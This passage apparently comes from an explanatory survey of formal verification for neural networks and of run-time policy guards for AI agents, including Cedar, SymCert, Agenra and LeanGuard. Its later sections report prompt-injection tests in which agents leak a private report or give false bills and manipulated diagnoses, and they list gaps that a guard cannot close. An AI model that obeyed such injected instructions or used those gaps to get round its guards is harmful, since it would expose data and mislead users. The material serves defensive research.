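Both checkers accepted every certificate. Checking with the verified one took more than four times as long as finding the proof, although checking a proof is normally easier than finding one. The researchers think replacing their simple lists with faster data structures would help considerably. They also left out certificates of 5 megabytes or more and turned off some of Marabou's optimisations, so the test provides little evidence about large networks. A certificate has to record every branch of the proof, so its size can double with each additional unit.

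Combining this checker with Vehicle would remove the weakest step in the car proof, which is taking ψ as an axiom. Daggitt and colleagues plan to import Marabou's proofs into Imandra, where ψ could then be proved as a theorem about the network.

### A network written in Lean

Even with a verified checker, the network in the certificate may not be the one that runs. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to a file and verify the file with a second program. Each program may interpret the file slightly differently, for example in how it pads the edges of an image. A fingerprint of the file can't detect the difference, because the file hasn't changed.

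*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by defining the network itself in Lean, despite the objections to doing so. TorchLean gives every network a single mathematical meaning, which it uses to run the network, train it and compute bounds on its outputs. It supports far more than three operators, including those used in language models. Each array's type includes its shape, so Lean rejects many common programming mistakes before the network runs.

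TorchLean's own proofs are still weak compared with those of specialised verifiers. On 30 problems about recognising handwritten digits, simple interval bounds in Lean proved none, and linear bounds proved six in 14 to 23 seconds. An external verifier found bounds that settled 13 in about eight seconds, but these count as results in Lean only once Lean has checked them. TorchLean doesn't yet have branch and bound, so it can't split a problem when its bounds are too loose.

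Precision also takes more computing time. Computers store numbers with limited digits, and researchers have exploited the resulting rounding errors to find inputs that violate supposedly proved conditions. TorchLean therefore includes an exact, bit-by-bit model of how a computer rounds. In a test with a neural controller, one stage of training took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with this model, roughly 80,000 times as long. The digit problems instead used Lean's ordinary fast arithmetic, which Lean's kernel can't reason about, so those results rely on that arithmetic being accurate. Code for graphics processors is also outside the kernel. George and colleagues list these assumptions openly.

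TorchLean therefore ties a proof more closely to the network that runs, while Vehicle can use the strongest available verifier and requires no information about the network except ψ.

### Ranges of numbers and sets of any size

The conditions in this section look quite different from those that {log} proves. The car's ψ concerns two numbers, each within a fixed range, and compares sums of numbers. There are infinitely many possible inputs, but they all have the same form. A rule about who may open which file, by contrast, concerns membership in sets and relations, and has to hold for any number of users and files. A network with a fixed number of inputs can't take in a relation of unlimited size.

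The two kinds of solver also face different difficulties. A verifier for ReLU networks, such as Marabou, has a fixed number of units to split, so in principle it always finishes, but it may need to check an astronomical number of cases. {log} works with sets of any finite size and often needs only a few cases, but it may never stop on some formulas about relations. Neither tool could replace the other, because {log}'s rules for unions and compositions wouldn't help with thousands of weighted sums, and Marabou doesn't support sets.

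One system can need both kinds of proof. Suppose a network in the office gives every message a risk score, and a program withdraws access to the payroll file when the score is above 0.8. {log} could prove that the program respects the access rules whatever the scores are. A verifier could supply a second proof, connected to the first only through the score, that small changes to certain inputs never push the score below 0.8.

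### How far away language models are

Even a small language model, with three billion parameters, is about 20 times the size of the largest network in the 2026 competition. It is about 40,000 times the size of the larger of the two vision transformers in the table, which are built on the same principle as language models. Their benchmark uses unusually shallow and narrow transformers, with one operation simplified, because transformers are so hard to verify. These networks recognise only about 60 per cent of the images in a simple test with ten kinds of object.

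Transformers are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. They multiply computed values by each other and use smooth curves such as the exponential function, so no single split turns such an operation into a straight line. A language model also generates one word piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. A condition on a reply of 200 word pieces therefore concerns 200 successive runs of the network, with a random choice after each. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers that works towards computing bounds for large GPT models.

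Even with faster verifiers, we would still need a suitable condition ψ to prove. For images, "small changes to the pixels don't change the label" is a sensible condition, because people can hardly see such changes. Text has no equivalent, because adding "not" to an instruction changes very little of the text but reverses its meaning, while two sentences that mean the same thing may have no words in common.

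The sentence classifier in the competition avoids this by leaving the language model out of the proof. Its designers start with sentences of a certain kind, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. They generate many rewordings of each sentence, and a language model turns each rewording into a list of 30 numbers. The range of inputs is the smallest box that contains all these lists, and the verifier must prove that a small network gives every point in the box the right label. A new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

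The designers suggest using such verified classifiers to filter messages before they reach a larger model. The filter would still depend on an unverified language model for its 30 numbers, and it would not limit what the larger model does with the messages that pass.

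## Checking an AI agent's actions at run time against a verified policy

A language model can't open a file or send an email by itself. It writes a request, and an ordinary program passes it to a tool, such as a file server or a mail program. A model connected to tools is called an agent. A guard between the request and the tool can limit what the agent does without any proof about the model, as in the example of the office assistant with three requests. Users, tools, files and permissions form finite relations, and the proof can treat the agent as any program that makes requests. Of all systems that contain a language model, agents therefore lead to theorems most like those about sets and relations that solvers handle well.

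### The path of one call

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to open the payroll file. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents, the call takes roughly this path:

1. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as *read* and *payroll*.
2. A gateway intercepts the request before it reaches the tool.
3. The gateway adds facts that the model cannot alter, such as the user's identity from a signed login token.
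4. A policy engine checks the request and these facts against the rules, and returns *allow* or *deny*.
5. If the answer is *allow*, the gateway passes the call to the tool. Otherwise the tool never receives it, and the agent gets a refusal.

The rules are outside the model because text from a stranger can mislead the model, which makes it unreliable at enforcing its own limits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a bulk discount for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The model can't invent the customer's status, which comes from the login token, but it does supply the number of items, so the rule has to restrict which numbers are acceptable.

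### Turning a policy into a formula

AgentCore's rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access rules. Each rule permits or forbids certain requests. A request names a principal (whoever is asking), an action and a resource, and may include details such as the amount of a refund. Cedar allows the request if at least one *permit* rule applies and no *forbid* rule does. The order of the rules therefore makes no difference, and Cedar denies any request that no rule covers. Cedar has no loops, so every evaluation ends.

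AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a tool that answers questions about such rules. One of its examples, slightly simplified, is:

```
permit (principal, action in [view, comment], resource)
when   { principal == resource.owner }
```

With p for the principal, a for the action and r for the resource, the rule becomes the formula

(a = view ∨ a = comment) ∧ p = owner(r)

To check whether a non-owner could ever view a resource, we add the constraints a = view and p ≠ owner(r), then use a solver such as cvc5 to look for a solution. There is none, because p can't both equal and differ from owner(r). So a non-owner can never view a resource. This holds for all users and resources, including those that nobody tested.

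In a photo-sharing application, the policy also lets everyone view and comment on image files that are not private. The same question now has a solution, in which Ben views Ana's public photo. The developers probably want this, but such a solution for a payroll file would be a warning.

The tool can also compare two versions of a policy. As with g = h in theorem T1, the comparison splits into two inclusions:

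| Does the new policy allow everything the old one did? | Did the old policy allow everything the new one does? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | equivalent |
| yes | no | more permissive |
| no | yes | less permissive |
| no | no | incomparable |

Suppose the developers split the photo policy into three rules, which permit access by owners, permit access to image files and forbid access to private files. The tool reports that this version is less permissive than the original, although the two look the same. A *forbid* rule overrides any *permit* rule, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. If the developers instead attach the exception for private files to the rule about images, the tool proves that the new version is equivalent to the original.

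### Proving the translation correct once

If the translation into formulas left out a condition, the solver would give a correct answer about the wrong policy. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a translator written in Lean, with a proof that its formulas always agree with Cedar. An earlier attempt at a direct proof in Dafny took about 8,000 lines for only part of the language, and the proof was fragile. *SymCert* splits the theorem into two general properties.

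For example, the translator turns the condition that a course on a learning platform has level "100" into the formula x = "100", where x stands for the unknown level.

- Interpretability means that it makes no difference whether we fill in the unknowns before or after translating. If we put "200" for x in the formula, we get *false*. If we translate the condition for a course already known to have level "200", we also get *false*.
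- Reducibility means that when nothing is unknown, the translation is simply the answer Cedar would give.

For a condition e, unknowns x and actual values v, this gives

translate(e, x) at x = v  =  translate(e, v)  =  Cedar's answer for e on v

so the formula agrees with Cedar on every request. Given the two properties, this proof takes four lines of Lean.

Proving the properties took most of the work. The translator builds its formulas only from small functions, such as one for "not" and one for "equals". Lean proves both properties once for each function, and the other parts of SymCert reuse these lemmas. The proofs took 505 hours, compared with 158 for the programs. After that, five analyses, including the comparison of two policies, took less than an hour to write and seven hours to prove. When Cedar added support for dates and times, a developer new to Lean extended SymCert in eight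 days.

SymCert repairs the solver's counterexamples so that every one a user sees is a situation that could occur. In Cedar, resources can belong to groups, and groups to larger groups, but no group may contain itself, even indirectly. Requiring this of all possible groups would take a quantifier, which can make the solver run out of time, so SymCert requires it only of the groups that the policy can reach. The solver may then return an impossible situation, such as a group that contains itself, among the groups the policy can't reach. SymCert removes these circles and reduces the solver's infinite solution to a finite one, and a Lean proof shows that the policy still makes the same decision.

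The theorems assume that the solver is correct. AWS runs a Rust translation of the Lean code, and it tests the two versions against each other daily on random inputs but has not proved that they match. On eight sample applications, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

### Rules in English

AgentCore's policy feature left its trial phase in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Administrators can write rules in English, and a language model translates them into Cedar. A program checks that each rule refers only to tools and arguments that exist. Cedar Analysis then looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions, and its findings guide corrections.

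AWS gives the example of a refund rule for customers whose status is gold *and* platinum, where the author meant *or*. No customer has both, so the rule never permits a refund. Another rule permits a discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order. The analysis also checks how rules interact. If one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, the permission has no effect.

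These checks catch rules that are suspicious regardless of what their author intended. If the administrator wrote $500 and the translation has $5,000, the rule still allows some refunds and denies others, so the checks don't flag it and a person has to notice the mistake. AWS reports that the checks make the translations significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

### Two harmless calls and one forbidden sequence

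Suppose Ana may read the payroll file and may also email people outside the office. Her AI assistant reads the file, then emails a summary of it to an outside address. The office wants to forbid this sequence, but a guard that considers only the current call, and allows both the read and the email, will also allow one after the other. The guard could ban all outside email, but then Ana couldn't send any, even on days when nobody opens the payroll file.

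A guard with one remembered value, c, can do better. At the start of a session, c is *false*.

```
read a file      allow if the user may read it
                 if it is confidential, set c := true
email outside    allow only if c = false
```

A suitable invariant is that while c is *false*, the assistant has read no confidential file in this session. This holds at the start, and every call preserves it. The guard allows outside email only while c is *false*, so the assistant can't send one after reading a confidential file. The proof is the same kind of induction as for the Chinese Wall policy, and it works for any agent and any number of calls. The rule is crude because it also blocks harmless outside emails once the assistant has read the payroll.

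Cedar has no such memory. It always gives the same answer to the same request, and its analysis relies on this (InfoQ, 2026). In August 2026, AWS added Dogwood to AgentCore, a language that contains Cedar and adds conditions on earlier calls. These conditions can require prior approval, depend on a running total, or forbid outside contact after the agent has handled confidential data. SymCert's theorems are about single requests, so they don't cover these conditions.

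Greenlight, a newer AWS service still in preview, analyses sequences of tool calls before the rules take effect. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that it looks for gaps and conflicts in the rules, including combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action. According to the industry analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a solver searches every order in which the agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule.

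### Permissions that run out

Memory makes policies harder to change safely. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give an example with two permissions, each good for one use. The first covers deleting file B and the second covers deleting file A. For each call, the guard uses up the first permission in the list that fits. Now somebody widens the first permission to cover either file:

| Calls | Original permissions | After widening |
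|---|---|---|
| delete A, then B | allowed | B refused |
| delete B, then A | allowed | allowed |
| delete A twice | second call refused | allowed |

After the change, deleting A uses up the wider permission, and the remaining permission doesn't cover B. Loosening the rule has therefore blocked a legitimate task and allowed a forbidden one. Comparing single requests would miss the blocked task, because each deletion is still possible on its own.

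Agenra can prove that a policy change still allows every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. The proof uses a relation between the old and new counts of used permissions. This relation must hold at the start. Whenever it holds and the old policy allows a call, the new policy must allow that call too, and the relation must still hold afterwards. By induction, the new policy then allows every old sequence, whatever its length. A Python program generates the relation and Lean checks it, so a wrong relation can't lead to a false certification. In a test with 51 changes, Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. The researchers wrote these changes themselves, so the result may not carry over to the changes that companies make. A change can also preserve every old sequence and still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email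 to two preserves them all but allows a second email.

Agenra's guard also tracks individual values, which is less crude than a single c for the whole session. In the main example, an agent has to send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. A tool called Sanitize extracts the public fields, and a directory supplies Alice's address. Before the email goes out, the guard checks that:

- the text came from Sanitize and has the label Public. A value made from several others normally gets the most sensitive of their labels, so a mixture of the summary and the full report is Confidential.
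- the address is the one from the directory.
- the permission to send is still unused. The guard uses it up before calling the mail program, so even a failed attempt counts.

The guard adds little delay. Workflows of three to five tool calls took between 1.3 and 3.0 milliseconds with the Lean guard, including the time to run the tools, and roughly half as long with an equivalent guard in Python.

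Shivakumar and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the policy on agents under attack. Without a guard, an agent based on the model Qwen leaked the private report in 15 of 20 attacks, and one based on Hermes leaked it in one of 20. With Agenra, neither agent leaked the report, and a simpler handwritten guard was just as effective. The attacks still disrupted the agents' work. With or without a guard, Qwen completed only five of the 20 tasks and Hermes ten, although both completed all five tasks in trials without an attack. In trials on GitHub tasks with Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials couldn't show whether a guard helps.

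### What a guard costs the agent

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, measured more closely how a guard affects an agent's work. Their guard allows a call exactly when

(some permit applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid applies) ∧ (no error occurs)

The last condition deals with missing information. If a rule forbids changes to shipped orders and an order has no recorded status, LeanGuard denies the change instead of assuming that the order hasn't shipped. Rules can also refer to the past. PREVIOUS looks at the event just before, ONCE at whether something has ever happened, and SINCE at whether a condition has held continuously since some event.

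The researchers defined the meaning of these rules separately, using a Lean library for temporal logic. They proved that the guard's program matches this definition for every policy and history. Lean checks the proofs when somebody builds the policy, so the proofs don't delay any calls.

The experiment tested five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, which simulates conversations about shopping, flights and phone contracts. One version of the guard told the agent only that it had blocked a tool call, while another also gave the broken rule and a hint.

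| | No guard | Guard, no explanation | Guard with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Forbidden calls carried out | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Blocked actions that the agent later carried out correctly | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

The zeros follow from the design, since the guard runs only calls that the policy allows, so the task results are more informative. The average drop of 1.8 percentage points with explanations could easily be chance, but the drop without them probably isn't. With explanations, success fell by almost eight points on the shopping tasks but rose slightly in the other two subjects. One of the shopping rules was stricter than the benchmark's own policy, which may account for part of the loss.

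Lean can sometimes correct a blocked call. For example, if an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and the agent tries to spend 70 more, Lean can propose 40 instead and prove that the policy allows it, provided that the task permits a smaller amount. When the researchers replayed the blocked calls, Lean found a provably acceptable replacement for 88 of the 252 that had failed because of a wrong argument. The search took a median of two milliseconds per call, but the running guard doesn't use it yet. Sankar and colleagues don't report how long an ordinary check takes.

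The guard prevented much more harmless work on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents. Agents completed only 12.5 per cent of the harmless tasks with the guard, compared with 53.1 per cent without it, because the policy let them read but not change anything. About half of the lost tasks were medical tasks in which the agent couldn't register the patient. The guard cut the success rate of attacks in the user's own message from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, and of attacks hidden in data from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require changes, agents completed 75 per cent of them with or without the guard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. The guard can therefore protect agents with little loss of harmless work if the policy fits that work, but most of DTap's results come from a policy that also prevented much of it.

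### What the proofs leave open

Each proof depends on assumptions about the programs and people around it:

| | Proved in Lean | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| SymCert | The answers to questions about a policy are right for every possible request | The solver is correct, and the Rust version matches the Lean one |
| Agenra | Calls stay within their limits, their arguments have the required origin, and certified changes preserve old sequences | Python passes on rules and calls correctly, tools do only what their descriptions state, and calls run one at a time |
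| LeanGuard | The guard allows a call only if the policy does | The facts about accounts and orders are right, and every call that matters passes through the guard |

A guard can't enforce a rule that its policy lacks. Agenra's policy originally didn't require the text of the email to come from Sanitize. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed the calls from their trials, the guard would have let through five emails with public text from the wrong source. They added the rule, which stops all five and still allows every legitimate way of doing the task. In LeanGuard's tests, a language model acting as judge flagged 88 conversations in which the guard had allowed every call. Some of the flags were mistakes, but others concerned rules that nobody had formalised, such as when to transfer a customer to a human. Some rules can't be formalised at all. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by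 CBINEWS, points out that finance can set a limit on refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

A run-time check can also fail to prevent harm because the facts it relies on are wrong. If the directory returns the wrong address for Alice, Agenra will make sure the report goes to that address. Greenlight's analysis assumes that tools accurately report what they did, so it can't detect an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". LeanGuard requires the customer's confirmation for some calls, but its proof shows only that an unused confirmation exists, not that the record matches what the customer said. In the tests, a language model produced these records, and in at least one case it left out the customer's limit on a payment.

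AgentCore checks only the traffic that goes through its gateway, so someone has to establish separately that the agent has no other connection. According to Dickson, Greenlight's documentation says that its permissions check covers the gateway the user names and doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach another one.

Actions that the policy allows can still do harm. An agent that may refund up to $500 can refund the wrong purchase. It can also do harm without calling any tool, through what it tells the user. In the DTap tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, all without the guard allowing a call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's answers, such as a false amount for a bill. Among direct attacks on medical agents, the three kinds that need a tool call never succeeded with the guard in place. The other five kinds, which include manipulated diagnoses and ignored allergies,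 still succeeded in 21 to 37 per cent of cases.
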